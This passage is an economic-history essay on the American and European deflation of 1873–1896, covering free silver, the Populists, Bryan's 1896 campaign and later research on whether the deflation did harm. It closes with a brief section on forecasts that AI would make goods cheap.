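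Under free coinage at the old ratio, a mine owner could have turned 50 cents' worth of silver into a legal dollar, and a farmer could have used that dollar to pay his mortgage. More money would have raised prices. The dollar would also have fallen against the pound, so wheat sold in Liverpool would have earned more dollars. Lenders would have lost, and so would wage earners whose pay rose more slowly than the price of bread.

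Congress compromised twice on silver. A law of 1878 required the Treasury to buy $2–4 million of silver a month, and the Treasury bought the minimum. The Sherman Silver Purchase Act of 1890 roughly doubled the purchases. Neither law stopped prices from falling.

### Chinese exclusion, 1882

White workers on the Pacific coast blamed Chinese labourers for low wages and unemployment in the 1870s. Thousands of Chinese men had built the western end of the first transcontinental railway, and many looked for other work when it was finished. In 1877 Denis Kearney's Workingmen's Party of California adopted the slogan "The Chinese must go."

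Congress gave these workers nearly everything they asked for. An 1882 law banned Chinese labourers, skilled or unskilled, from entering the country for ten years and barred courts from granting citizenship to Chinese residents. According to the National Archives' *Chinese Exclusion Act (1882)*, it was the first federal law to shut out an ethnic group of workers on the grounds that they endangered good order. Congress renewed the ban in 1892, made it permanent in 1902 and repealed it only in 1943.

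The census of 1880 counted about 105,000 Chinese residents, or 0.2% of the population. The slump of the 1870s was just as bad in Pennsylvania, where hardly any of them lived, so banning Chinese immigration could not have cured it. Congress also risked little by passing the ban, since the people it harmed had no votes.

### The Interstate Commerce Act and the Sherman Act

In the *Wabash* case of 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate traffic between states. Most grain on its way to Chicago or New York crossed a state line, so the Granger laws lost much of their effect. Congress had considered more than 150 railway bills over nearly twenty years. It passed the Interstate Commerce Act within four months of the ruling, with support from farmers, merchants and some railway managers.

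The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of any increase. They could not grant secret rebates, charge more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line, or divide traffic with competitors. A new Interstate Commerce Commission heard complaints. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* notes that some of these rules encouraged competition while others penalised it. The law also required "reasonable and just" charges without defining them, and the ban on charging more for shorter journeys applied only where conditions were "substantially similar". In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that competition at the more distant town counted as a different condition, so railways could again charge more to reach the town in between. It also ruled that year that the commission could not set rates.

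Cattle farmers sold mostly to a few Chicago meat packers, whom they accused of agreeing to keep prices down. Stewart traces part of the pressure for the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to these farmers. The act made it a crime to monopolise trade between states or conspire to restrain it, but the government enforced it weakly. In 1890 the five largest cigarette makers combined as the American Tobacco Company, and tobacco growers who had sold to competing buyers now had only one. The Supreme Court did not order the company's break-up until 1911.

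### The Farmers' Alliance and the Omaha platform

By 1890 the Farmers' Alliances, which replaced the Grange, also had about 1.5 million members. Black farmers in the South had a separate organisation because the white one would not admit them.

Southern cotton growers without cash got seed and food on credit from the local merchant and pledged their crop as security. The merchant often accepted only cotton and bought the crop himself, so he influenced the price of both the supplies and the cotton. According to the University of Groningen's history, an estimated 80% of the South's Black farmers and 40% of its white ones lived under this system. Many planted more cotton to get out of debt, which pushed its price down further. In 1888, just before the harvest, a cartel raised the price of the jute cloth used to wrap cotton bales by more than 60%. Alliance members organised a boycott and wrapped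 their next crop in cotton cloth.

The movement's size needs explaining, since farmers could benefit from lower freight rates without paying dues to the group that won them. According to Stewart, the Dakota Alliance solved this problem by limiting its co-operative marketing to members and having its township branches put pressure on neighbours who stayed out. German and Norwegian immigrants were much more likely than others to join, especially where many of their countrymen lived nearby.

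In July 1892 delegates of the new People's Party, or Populists, met in Omaha, Nebraska. They blamed falling prices on a shortage of currency and asked for free coinage of silver and at least $50 of money per person, roughly twice the amount in circulation. They also wanted a graduated income tax, postal savings banks, public ownership of railways and telegraphs, and government loans to farmers at no more than 2% a year, secured by stored crops. In the preamble to their platform, they described a nation divided into "tramps and millionaires" (Teaching American History, *Populist Party Platform 1892*). The convention also passed resolutions supporting shorter working hours and tighter limits on immigration.

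Their candidate, James Weaver, won 8.5% of the national vote. He carried Colorado, Idaho, Kansas and Nevada, but won under 5% in Iowa and Illinois, which were also farm states.

### The crash of 1893 and Coxey's march

Under the 1890 law, the Treasury bought silver with notes that holders could exchange for gold. In early 1893, people who doubted that the government could keep paying out gold exchanged their notes, and the Treasury's gold reserve shrank. Railroads and banks failed that spring and summer. Country banks kept part of their reserves in New York, where city banks lent the money to stock traders, so a panic there cut off credit to distant farms.

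President Grover Cleveland, a Democrat who supported the gold standard, blamed the silver purchases and called Congress into special session to end them, which it did by November. The vote split both main parties by region. Fifteen of the eighteen Democratic senators who opposed repeal were Southerners, and seven of the eight Republican opponents came from silver-mining states.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Today Is Like the 1890s* puts unemployment at nearly 20% in the depression that followed the Panic of 1893, though some later estimates are closer to 12%. In the spring of 1894 Jacob Coxey, an Ohio quarry owner and Populist, led a march of unemployed men to Washington. He wanted Congress to print $500 million and hire the unemployed to build roads. About 500 marchers arrived. Police arrested Coxey at the Capitol, a court jailed him for walking on the grass, and Congress ignored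 his plan.

The Populist vote rose by 41% in the elections of 1894, but Republicans gained much more, adding more than a hundred seats in the House of Representatives. Most voters who wanted to punish the government for the depression chose the other established party.

### Bryan's campaign in 1896

The Democrats abandoned Cleveland's policy in July 1896 and nominated William Jennings Bryan, a 36-year-old former congressman from Nebraska, on a platform of free silver. The Populists, who did not want to split the silver vote, nominated him too. Bryan campaigned mainly on silver and left out the Populists' more radical demands, such as public ownership of the railroads.

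Bryan's Republican opponent, William McKinley, supported the gold standard and high tariffs and spent about five times as much on his campaign. Industrial workers had little reason to want higher prices, since lower prices accounted for much of the rise in their living standards. McKinley offered them tariffs to protect their jobs, and some employers warned that orders depended on his victory. Bryan carried only 12 of the 82 cities with more than 45,000 people. He won 176 of the 224 electoral votes he needed.

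### Why farmers rebelled if their incomes were rising

Farmers believed they were getting poorer, but the evidence does not support this for farmers as a whole. Crop prices fell about as fast as other prices, and output per farmer rose. Direct figures on farm incomes are scarce, but Stewart concludes from them that incomes were probably not falling, although Kansas and Nebraska had real distress in the 1890s. In a survey of economic historians published in 1995, 22% agreed that Midwestern farm protest was a reaction to worsening economic conditions, and 52% disagreed.

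Wheat growers did worse than average. A bushel of wheat bought about 17% less in 1896 than in 1873, so a grower had to produce a fifth more to buy the same goods. Many did, with better machines and more land, but those who had borrowed to buy them still owed the money.

One explanation is money illusion, mistaking a fall in money income for a fall in real income. Klein and colleagues find this unlikely, because people who followed the price of wheat would also have known what they paid for boots and sugar. Interest payments were also a real loss, which money illusion isn't needed to explain.

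Deflation hurt indebted farmers more the longer their loans lasted, but sources disagree about how long that was. Stewart says the typical mortgage lasted under five years, short enough for borrowers and lenders to foresee much of the fall in prices, while Eichengreen and colleagues describe contracts of five years or longer. At 2% deflation a year, the real value of a debt grows by about 11% over five years, which is a burden but rarely ruinous. Few farms went into foreclosure, but protest was strongest in the states with the most foreclosures, perhaps because farmers who had seen a neighbour lose a farm feared losing their own.

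Stewart favors risk as the explanation for farmers' protests, and he believes most economic historians agree. Farmers had moved onto dry plains where rain often failed. In a closed local market, a poor harvest at least raised the price, but once wheat sold on a world market, a Kansas farmer could have a poor harvest and still get a low price. Across fourteen northern states, protest was stronger where prices, yields and incomes varied more. Risk also explains why mortgage rates were two or three percentage points higher on the frontier than in the Northeast, but not why farmers directed so much of their anger at the railways.

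In *A Reappraisal of the Causes of Farm Protest in the United States*, Mayhew (1972) argued that farmers objected to commercialisation itself, which had left them needing cash for nearly everything and therefore dependent on bankers, merchants and railways. Klein and colleagues report that this was the most popular explanation in the 1995 survey. It is hard to test because the places that had most recently turned to commercial farming also had the most debt, the least reliable rain and the longest journey to market.

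The remaining candidate is the cost of local freight. Rail rates fell, but so did crop prices, and freight took nearly as large a share of the crop's value in 1890 as in 1865. Dakota farmers complained that freight took a third of the price of their wheat. Distance also magnified every fall in the market price. Suppose wheat sells for $1.00 in New York and a Dakota farmer gets 70 cents after 30 cents for transport and handling. If the New York price drops 20% to 80 cents and the charges stay the same, he gets 50 cents, a drop of 29%.

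### The Populist vote of 1892 and the cost of reaching market

Klein and colleagues tested the freight explanation using election results. At the end of 1890 farmers in the Dakotas received about 30% less for wheat than farmers in New York State, and the states with the largest price gaps tended to vote more heavily for Weaver. County prices do not survive, so they used the estimated cost of shipping a ton from each of 2,285 counties to New York or Chicago by the cheapest route. They compared counties within the same state and allowed for the number of farms, mortgage interest, the importance of wheat, and the shares of urban, foreign-born and Black residents.

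The shipping estimates apply the same rates everywhere: 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 by water and 23.1 by wagon, plus 50 cents for each transfer. Twenty miles by wagon therefore cost about as much as 730 miles by rail. Shipping between New York and a county 1,300 miles away by rail cost $8.19 a ton, while a county another twenty miles away by wagon faced a cost of $13.31. By the study's estimate, the Populist share of the vote was about seven points higher in the second county.

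A doubling of the cost of reaching New York is associated with a Populist vote share about ten points higher. (Klein and colleagues give fourteen, but their coefficient of 0.145 applies to the natural logarithm of cost, which rises by only 0.69 when cost doubles.) The result hardly changes without Colorado, Montana and Nevada, where silver mining could explain the vote. The estimate for the cost of reaching Chicago is about half as large and could be due to chance. The New York result depends on comparing counties within states, since an ordinary regression across the whole country shows no effect.

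Because the rates are uniform, the study measures remoteness and cannot show whether a railway with no competitors charged too much, which was the farmers' main accusation. Klein and colleagues claim only that farmers saw the New York price in their newspaper and resented the difference, not that the charges were unfair. Eastern farmers also faced lower prices as western grain arrived, but unlike Dakota farmers, they could switch to milk and vegetables for nearby cities, much as Danish farmers switched to butter. In California, wheat growers who could ship by water gave the Populists little support.

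Counties with more Chinese residents voted less for the Populists. Klein and colleagues attribute this to Chinese voters rejecting a party hostile to them, but very few Chinese residents could vote because the law barred Chinese immigrants from citizenship. The result therefore needs a different explanation.

### How much worse conditions had to be for Bryan to win

Eichengreen and colleagues studied Bryan's share of the vote in about 2,400 counties. For each county, they calculated how much changes in national prices between 1886 and 1895 had reduced the value of the crops it grew in 1890. The average fall was 22%, but corn lost 54% and wheat 30%, while cotton and tobacco lost only 6%. They also included mortgage interest rates, miles of railway per square mile, drought, religion, race, manufacturing and the Democratic vote of 1892, and compared counties within states.

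The table compares the main results of the two studies, with 95% margins of error. The 1896 figures come from the simplest of the three methods Eichengreen and colleagues tried.

| Vote | Difference between counties | Effect on vote share, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populists, 1892 | twice the cost of reaching New York | +10 | ±6 |
| Populists, 1892 | twice the cost of reaching Chicago | +5 | ±6 |
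| Bryan, 1896 | crop prices fell 10 points further | +1.3 | ±0.9 |
| Bryan, 1896 | mortgage rate 1 point higher | +1.3 | ±0.7 |
| Bryan, 1896 | 0.1 miles more railway per square mile | −0.6 | ±0.7 |

Cotton and tobacco counties voted for Bryan far more heavily than expected from the modest fall in their crop prices, which fits farmers' complaints about local merchants and the tobacco monopoly. Counties with severe drought in 1895–96 leaned towards McKinley. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that farmers did not blame the gold standard for the drought, or that they blamed the Democrats, who were in office.

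The economists then asked how much worse conditions had to be for Bryan to win. They lowered crop prices in every county until his predicted electoral votes passed 224. Prices had to fall by about 42% instead of 22%, and only 40 counties had seen a fall of more than 40%. Alternatively, the average mortgage rate had to be 10% instead of 8%. The recent growth in the number of banks had lowered rates by much less than two points, although 14% of counties already paid 10% or more. Rates one point higher and crop prices ten points lower would together also have been enough, but no change in railway density would have elected him.

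This is compatible with Bryan needing only 19,436 more votes to win, because those votes had to fall in exactly the right states. Low crop prices would have moved votes everywhere, including in states he had already won or could never win. Each of the two single changes adds about 2.6 points to his share. He lost Ohio by nearly five points, so he needed roughly that much to win it.

Like the study of Prussian counties, this one cannot detect an effect that all counties shared. The depression after 1893 was national, and it may have hurt Bryan because his party held the presidency but also helped him because he appealed to discontented voters. Crop prices also began to recover in 1896, so the election was better timed for McKinley than it would have been a year earlier.

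Klein and colleagues criticise Eichengreen and colleagues for studying the 1896 election, because Bryan's vote combined Populists with lifelong Democrats, whereas the Populists had their own candidate in 1892. They also argue that Eichengreen and colleagues pay too little attention to distance from market. The first objection has some force, although Eichengreen and colleagues reduce the problem by allowing for the Democratic vote of 1892. The same problem affects the 1892 election, which Klein and colleagues use. In Colorado, Idaho, Kansas, North Dakota and Wyoming, the Democrats put up no electors for Cleveland, and many of their supporters voted for Weaver, the Populist candidate. Both studies find that counties with few railways were more likely to vote for the protest candidate.

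### How the established parties absorbed the revolt

Iowa and Nebraska are neighbours with similar farms, but Weaver won 42% in Nebraska and under 5% in Iowa. The historian Jeffrey Ostler's explanation is that a third party had little to offer in Iowa because both Republicans and Democrats had taken up the farmers' demands and passed state reforms. The Democrats did the same nationally in 1896 when they adopted silver, and the Populists never recovered as a separate party.

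Tariffs brought in most of the federal government's revenue, and Republicans won voters' support for them by spending much of the money on pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War. By the 1890s more than half of elderly native-born men in the North received a pension, worth about 30% of average earnings. The programme was larger than Bismarck's old-age pensions, but it excluded the South and most recent immigrants.

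Southern Democrats responded to the Populists with both concessions and exclusion. They adopted the Populists' attacks on railways and trusts, and warned white farmers that a third party would endanger white supremacy. Between 1890 and 1910 Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules to take the vote from most Black men and many poor white men. The constitutional order held at the national level, where Bryan telegraphed his congratulations to McKinley two days after the 1896 election, but millions of citizens in the South lost the means to settle conflicts by voting.

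Farmers won several of their other demands later. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power to set maximum railway rates in 1906 and created postal savings banks in 1910. The Supreme Court had struck down the 1894 income tax a year after Congress passed it, but a constitutional amendment allowed the tax again in 1913. Another amendment that year let voters elect senators directly. In 1916 Congress set up federal farm mortgages and a system of licensed warehouses whose receipts farmers could borrow against. The railways stayed privately owned, and the gold standard lasted until 1933. Farmers got the rising prices they had wanted from silver because new mines in South Africa and Australia increased the supply of gold.

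## Why prices fell and whether it did harm: the research since the 1880s

By the late 1880s economists agreed that wholesale prices had fallen by about 30% since around 1870, but they disagreed about the cause. One group credited machines, railways and steamships, which had made goods cheaper to produce and deliver. Another blamed a shortage of gold, which made each ounce buy more goods. Debtors had a strong interest in the answer because governments could address a gold shortage by changing their coinage, but could not undo the new technology.

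### Wells and the prices that did not fall

Wells, a leading advocate of the machine explanation, examined the staple goods of world trade one at a time to find out why each had become cheaper. Cotton spindles turned 4,000 times a minute in 1874 and 10,000 times in 1885. Planters had begun growing the trees that yield quinine. The price of sugar fell by more than half between 1880 and 1887, mainly because European governments paid their producers to export it.

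Wells argued that if gold had become more valuable, it should have bought more of everything. Yet a gold coin bought less domestic service in the 1880s than before, and no more handmade lace, cut glass or gloves. The prices of traded goods had not fallen uniformly either. The German economist Adolf Soetbeer sorted a hundred commodities into seven classes and compared their prices in 1886 with those of 1871–75.

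| Class of goods | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| Mining and smelting products | 40% |
| Miscellaneous goods | 32% |
| Farm crops | 31% |
| Textiles | 24% |
| Cattle and fish products | 23% |
| Colonial goods | 12% |
| Tropical fruits | 7% |

A shortage of gold would lower the prices of iron and figs alike, so something else must explain why prices in one class of goods fell nearly six times as far as in another. But prices fell in every class, and cheaper steel does not by itself lower the average of all prices. If steelworkers become twice as productive and housemaids do not, the price of steel must halve relative to housework. Steel could fall to half its old price while the maid's wage stays the same, or it could keep its old price while her wage doubles. The outcome depends on how much money people have to spend.

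Wells's evidence on handmade goods therefore counts against a crude version of the gold theory, in which the money supply shrinks and all prices fall, including wages, but not against the claim that money grew more slowly than output.

His evidence from India is weaker. Indian prices were only about 2% lower in 1880–84 than in 1870–74, and Wells took this to mean that prices held steady where production had not changed. But India's money was silver, which lost roughly a quarter of its value in gold between 1873 and 1886, so Indian goods kept their price in rupees but became much cheaper in gold. Prices thus held steady in a country with silver money but not in countries with gold money, as Wells's opponents would have predicted. The comparison is imperfect, because India also had far fewer new factories.

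### The case against gold

Those opponents were mostly bimetallists, who wanted governments to coin both gold and silver at a fixed ratio. France had done so for most of the century, at 15.5 ounces of silver to one of gold. People brought gold to the French mint after the discoveries in California and Australia, and silver when it was plentiful, so the money supply could grow with the output of either metal.

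This arrangement broke down in the 1870s. The blog Money Markets and Misperceptions (2013) quotes the economist Milton Friedman's list of the countries that stopped treating silver as standard money. Germany began in 1871, and France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland followed in 1873. The Scandinavian countries, the Netherlands and Russia did the same in 1875–76, and Austria in 1879. All of them now wanted gold, while world gold output fell from an average of $135 million a year in 1851–55 to $101 million in 1881–85.

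A rule of thumb connects the two explanations:

growth of prices ≈ growth of money + growth in how fast money changes hands − growth of output

If output grows by 3% a year, money grows by 2%, and people spend money as quickly as before, prices fall by about 1% a year. Better machines make output grow faster, and scarce gold makes money grow more slowly. Prices would stop falling if output grew by only 2% or if money grew by 3%. Those who blamed machines and those who blamed gold in the 1880s could therefore both have been right about the cause, but only the bimetallists had a way to stop the fall without slowing the growth of output.

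Wells replied that gold was not scarce. Banks in the leading countries held $1 in gold for every $3.60 of their notes in the early 1870s and $1 for every $2.40 in 1885. These figures also fit the view that gold was scarce, because at the earlier ratio the same gold would have backed 50% more notes.

He also pointed out that merchants hardly used coin. On one day in June 1881, cheques and other forms of credit made up 95% of American national banks' receipts. But banks had to hold cash for withdrawals, so the supply of cash still limited how much they could lend. When a bank lost gold, it raised its interest rate and lent less, and merchants who had bought goods on credit had to sell. This is the usual explanation of how scarce gold would make a seller accept a lower price, which Wells had complained that nobody could explain.

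He also cited low interest rates, since he thought scarce money should be expensive to borrow. But lenders who expect prices to fall will accept lower rates, as Bemis acknowledged, so low rates fit either theory.

### A divided commission

A British commission on the depression of trade gave falling prices "a leading place" among the causes, as quoted in *Prices And Gold*, an extract on Chest of Books. The government appointed a second commission in 1886 to study gold and silver. In an 1887 letter to its chairman, the banker Alfred de Rothschild argued for keeping the gold standard and against bimetallism.

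The twelve members of the Gold and Silver Commission split evenly in their 1888 report over why prices had fallen. They all agreed that France and its partners had broken the link between gold and silver in 1873. Six thought that prices had fallen mainly for reasons unrelated to either metal, and that gold had contributed an amount nobody could measure. The other six argued that production had always been getting cheaper, so cheaper production could not explain an abnormal fall that began only when the link broke. According to *The Bimetallism Commission*, a newspaper report of November 1888, a group led by Louis Malet wanted Britain to join other countries in restoring bimetallism, but Britain stayed on gold.

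The six bimetallists underrated how unusual the technical changes were. American rail freight rates fell by more than 5% a year between 1873 and 1879, an unusually fast decline. But their argument about timing was good, and it got a further test after 1896, when the supply of gold changed while the new machines remained in use.

### New gold after 1896

World gold production grew quickly after 1890, as miners opened the South African fields and found more gold in Australia and North America. By 1913 output was about four times its 1890 level. Prices stopped falling and began to rise at almost the same time. *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold* (Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish, 2010) dates the sharpest change in the price trend to 1896 for Britain and Germany, 1897 for the United States and 1898 for France. According to Bry's figures, living costs then rose 18% in the United States, 23%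 in Britain and 39% in Germany by 1913.

Technical progress continued after 1896. Real income in Britain and the United States grew slightly faster after the mid-1890s than before, and in Germany it grew only slightly more slowly. Factories were adopting electric motors, and ships were still getting larger. If better machines were enough to make the average price fall, it should have kept falling.

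This is the best single piece of evidence for the monetary side, though it is not a controlled experiment. By the 1890s American settlers had taken much of the best farmland, which would have slowed the fall in grain prices even without the new gold. The new gold was also partly a result of the deflation. Governments fixed the price of gold in money, so when other prices fell, a miner's costs fell but the price of his gold did not. The economist Hugh Rockoff argued that this encouraged people to look for gold and to refine it better. The gold standard could therefore correct falling prices, but the correction took more than twenty years.

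### From "great depression" to "good deflation"

Twentieth-century historians turned from asking why prices had fallen to asking whether the fall had hurt anyone. In *The Myth of the Great Depression* (1969), the British economic historian S. B. Saul argued that the years from 1873 to 1896 had little in common except falling prices. *The deflation of 1873-1896*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that recommends Saul, accepts that the years up to 1879 were turbulent but calls the period after that one of the most beneficial in human history, because the world economy adjusted to deflation while people built the foundations of modern life.

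Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had made a similar point about the United States in their 1963 monetary history, which showed that real income could grow quickly while prices fell. In *The Postbellum Deflation and its Lessons for Today*, Beckworth (2007) asked whether that deflation was harmless.

Economists now distinguish between good and bad deflation. In a good deflation, prices fall because businesses can supply more, and output rises. In a bad deflation, people spend less, and businesses cut both prices and production. Deflation can also be neutral, if a shortage of money lowers all prices and wages together without changing output. Prices fall in all three cases, so researchers have to look at output as well.

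### How Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish separated money from supply

Bordo and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to do this. They used yearly figures for the general price level, real output, and the money supply (including bank deposits) in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913, when all three were on the gold standard.

They began by forecasting each year's growth in the three series from growth in the previous two years:

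Δy(t) = a + B₁Δy(t−1) + B₂Δy(t−2) + e(t)

Here Δy(t) is the growth of prices, output and money in year t, and e(t) is the forecast error. Thirty-odd years is a short sample for this method, and the deflationary years up to 1896 left only 14 usable observations for each country. The economists therefore assumed that the B terms, which describe how one year affects the next, were the same in all three countries. Pooling the countries in this way gave them 42 observations for the deflationary years, and their tests did not reject the assumption.

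The economists assumed that each miss, e(t), came from a mix of three kinds of shock, which they told apart by how long the effects lasted.

| Shock | Lasting effect on prices | Lasting effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Money supply | allowed | allowed |
| Supply, such as a new technology | assumed to be zero | allowed |
| Other changes in demand | assumed to be zero | assumed to be zero |

Output in a given year might be 3% higher than forecast and prices 2% lower. The method attributes the fall in prices to supply if prices usually climb back after such surprises, and to money if they usually stay down. Finally, the economists replayed each country's history with only one kind of shock at a time to see which replay came closest to what had happened.

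Money shocks accounted for nearly all the movement in prices in all three countries. Supply shocks explained almost all the movement in output in Britain and Germany. They were also the main influence on output in the United States, although money had a noticeable effect there in several years, which fits the usual view that American banking made slumps worse. The world's stock of gold explained little over the whole period, but in a test of 1880–96 alone it accounted for part of the movement in prices, and changes within each country's money supply accounted for another part.

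They concluded that scarce money had lowered prices with little damage to output, so the deflation was mainly good. They suggested that this was because prices and wages adjusted quickly in that period.

This result does little to settle the argument between Wells and the bimetallists, because the study's method largely decided the point in the bimetallists' favor in advance. The method assumes that a new technology cannot lower prices permanently, because when one country's goods become cheaper, foreigners buy more of them and pay in gold, which raises prices again. That reasoning works for a single country but not when steel and freight become cheaper everywhere at once, because the world as a whole cannot import gold. The study itself found that supply shocks in the three countries tended to occur together. Under its method, a worldwide technical change that permanently lowered prices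 would have counted as a money shock.

The method also takes each country's average rate of price change as given, separately for the years before and after 1896. The shocks therefore explain why prices fell faster in some years than in others, but not the steady part of the fall, for which machines and gold remain equally plausible causes. The study does show that output did not follow the swings in money very closely, and this result holds whether or not machines caused the steady fall in prices.

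Related studies by some of the same economists found more mixed results. Bordo and Redish (2003), in *Is Deflation depressing?*, compared the United States with Canada and found that scarce money and growing supply had both lowered prices, so the deflation could not be classed simply as good or bad. Money also affected output more in Canada than in the United States. The 2010 study added France and found that money had no lasting effect on output in the European countries, whereas the United States had both good and bad deflation.

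The general view in all three countries in the 1880s and 1890s was that falling prices were depressing, and Bordo and colleagues doubted that a true deflation today, even a good one, would be any more popular. They suggest that people may have been discontented because they had not expected prices to fall or because money illusion misled them.

Their account of expectations is inconsistent, however. They take the small effect on output as a sign that people largely foresaw the fall in prices, but in the next paragraph suggest that people were unhappy because they had not foreseen it. Whether people foresaw the fall matters for debtors, because lower interest rates could compensate them only for a fall that was expected.

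Friedman and Schwartz argued that slow money growth caused money wages to fall in the 1880s, after a rise in the 1870s, and that this led to labour unrest. Bry's wage figures instead show steep cuts in the 1870s and a recovery afterwards.

### Kaufmann's correction for bad price data

Most cross-country studies find only a weak link between deflation and slow growth once they leave out the 1930s. Kaufmann (2017), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, argues that poor data are part of the reason. The usual test compares average growth in years when prices fell with average growth in years when they rose. Errors in the price index put some years in the wrong group, which shrinks the measured gap in growth.

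Estimates of American consumer prices in the nineteenth century are prone to error because historians had few shop prices to work with and almost none for services. For part of the period they estimated rents from the cost of building materials and the wages of unskilled workers. To measure the error this causes, Kaufmann built a price index for 1957–2016 by the same crude methods and compared it with the official one, adjusting both for the high inflation of that period. By the adjusted official index, prices fell in 21% of the years in which the crude index showed them rising, and rose in 10% of the years in which it showed them falling.

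These error rates give a correction:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 0.21 − 0.10) = true gap × 0.69

In the raw American data for 1800–1899, output per head grew 1.45 percentage points a year more slowly when prices fell. Dividing by 0.69 gives an estimated true gap of 2.1 points. Kaufmann built a second index from wholesale prices, which differed from the first on the direction of prices in a quarter of all years. He combined the two to get an estimate of 2.4 points. The table shows his results with 95% margins of error calculated from his standard errors.

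| Years of falling prices | Growth of output per head compared with other years, in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All, uncorrected | −1.5 | ±1.4 |
| All, corrected | −2.4 | ±1.6 |
| Prices fell less than 3% | +2.2 | ±2.5 |
| Prices fell 3% or more | −3.6 | ±1.4 |
| Fall lasted one year | −2.8 | ±1.5 |
| Fall lasted two years or more | −2.3 | ±1.5 |
| Money grew slowly, 1868–99 | −5.3 | ±3.3 |
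| Money grew faster, 1868–99 | −3.0 | ±3.4 |

Only steep falls in prices went with slow growth. Kaufmann found no significant difference between monetary deflations, when money grew by less than 3%, and other deflations, which is a problem for the view that a deflation due to machines is harmless. But the comparison covers only about thirty years, and although the estimates differ by more than two points, the margins of error are too wide to show whether the difference is real.

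The gap of 2.4 points is a correlation, and Kaufmann leaves open whether falling prices hurt business or slumps pushed prices down. The link remained after he allowed for stock market falls and banking crises. The century he studied also includes the aftermath of two wars and long periods when the dollar was off the gold standard, so it is at best a rough guide to the Long Depression.

The 3% limit helps to reconcile Kaufmann with Bordo and colleagues. On the Minneapolis Fed's index, American prices fell by 4.1% a year between 1873 and 1879, hardly changed between 1884 and 1893, and dropped again after the crash of 1893. The steep falls that went with slow growth were thus mostly over before 1880, when the data of Bordo and colleagues begin, and returned briefly after 1893. The slow fall in prices during the 1880s belongs to the milder group, in which growth was no worse than usual.

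Even the steep fall in prices in the 1870s did not stop a recovery. Davis's index of American industrial output reached its low point in 1875, and prices kept falling for four more years. This suggests that the crash, more than the deflation that followed it, was the main cause of industry's worst years. But falling prices increased the burden on debtors whether or not industry was recovering.

### Ahamed, James and the end of silver

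Friedman (1990), in *The Crime of 1873*, blamed a single American law for much of the damage. He called dropping the silver dollar "a mistake that had highly adverse consequences". He argued that if the United States had gone on coining silver freely, it would have absorbed much of the silver that other countries were selling and needed less of their gold. By 1896, he added, Bryan's attempt to bring back silver coinage came too late.

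François Velde examined the same question in a later paper, also called *The Crime of 1873*, with a model of how people choose between two metals as money. He concluded that the ratio between gold and silver would have stayed stable for another twenty years if the United States had kept both as money. The country would then have had sharp inflation early in the twentieth century, though it would have been milder if India had stayed on silver. His result supports Friedman's claim that the fall in prices was avoidable, but not that silver would have given Americans steady prices permanently.

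Ahamed's *1873* gives particular politicians much of the blame for the mistake of adopting a pure gold standard. James (2026) describes two of them in *When Globalization Unravels*, a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Senator John Sherman went to a monetary conference in Paris in 1867 and came home convinced that the United States should give up silver. President Ulysses Grant saw that a lack of money was causing misery, but he deferred to the financial establishment and vetoed a bill to increase the money supply.

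Harold James, a historian at Princeton, thinks this account depends too much on individual decisions. He attributes the deflation and the farmers' misery instead to the growth of world trade. The steamship lowered the price of food, which hurt farmers and helped factory workers in the towns. The Dangerous Economist's *'1873' Review* (2026) quotes another review, in which the financial writer James Grant also attributes much of the fall in prices to transport and factory machinery. A reviewer at Shulmaven (2026) objects that Ahamed confuses deflation with depression, since output never collapsed.

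Ahamed has a stronger case for the 1870s than his critics allow, at least in the United States. The country still used greenbacks between 1873 and 1879, and a paper dollar rose from about 88 cents in gold to a full dollar. American prices fell by 22% in paper dollars, but by only about 12% in gold. Nearly half of the fall therefore came from the decision to raise the value of the paper dollar, rather than from technical advances such as the steamship.

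James's explanation works better for farm prices than for prices in general. If the supply of goods alone explained the fall, average prices should not have started rising in 1896, when ships and railways were still carrying more grain every year. The mid-century boom is also hard to explain without gold. *The year the bubble burst* (Edwards, 2026), another review of Ahamed, traces the railway lending that ended in the crash to the gold discoveries in California and the Australian colony of Victoria.

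### Dividing up the fall in the price of wheat

Wheat prices show roughly how much each cause mattered to a farmer. The American export price of wheat fell by 50 cents a bushel between 1873 and 1896, while American living costs fell by 32%. If overall prices had held steady and wheat had become cheaper only relative to other goods, a bushel would have sold for about 96 cents in 1896.

| | Price of a bushel | Bushels needed to pay $100 of interest |
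|---|---|---|
| 1873 | $1.15 | 87 |
| 1896, if average prices had not changed | $0.96 | 105 |
| 1896, as it was | $0.65 | 154 |

About 19 of the 50 cents came from wheat losing value against other goods, and about 31 came from the general fall in prices. This division is rough, because a different monetary system might also have changed how much land farmers ploughed and how much railways borrowed. Gold doesn't explain all of the 31 cents either, since output grew unusually fast and the money supply would have had to grow unusually fast to keep up.

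Even so, the research since Wells supports a fairly firm distinction between the effects of the two causes. Technology and new land determined which prices fell most. The monetary system strongly influenced whether the average price also fell, and therefore how much heavier debts became. Economists have not settled how much the slow deflation after 1879 held back output, though the evidence for serious harm is weak outside the years after the two crashes.

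Better money would have helped some people much more than others. The indebted farmer in the table would have needed 18 more bushels to pay his interest instead of 67 more. An English wheat grower who could not match American costs would have lost his market anyway.

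## AI and prices, 2021–2026

The best-known forecast that AI would make almost everything cheap came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he argued that once AI systems could do enough of the work, the labour needed to produce goods and services would cost almost nothing. He asked readers to imagine decades in which the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halved every two years. The title refers to the rule of thumb that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

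The halving every two years that Altman described means a fall of 29% a year, so something that cost $100 in 2021 would cost less than $18 in 2026. American consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *SF FedViews*, and inflation had been above the official 2% target for about five years. Altman tied the fall in prices to AI doing far more of the world's work than it does now, so this does not refute him. But by 2026, AI itself was the only product whose price had fallen at anything like the rate he described.

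### The price of AI itself

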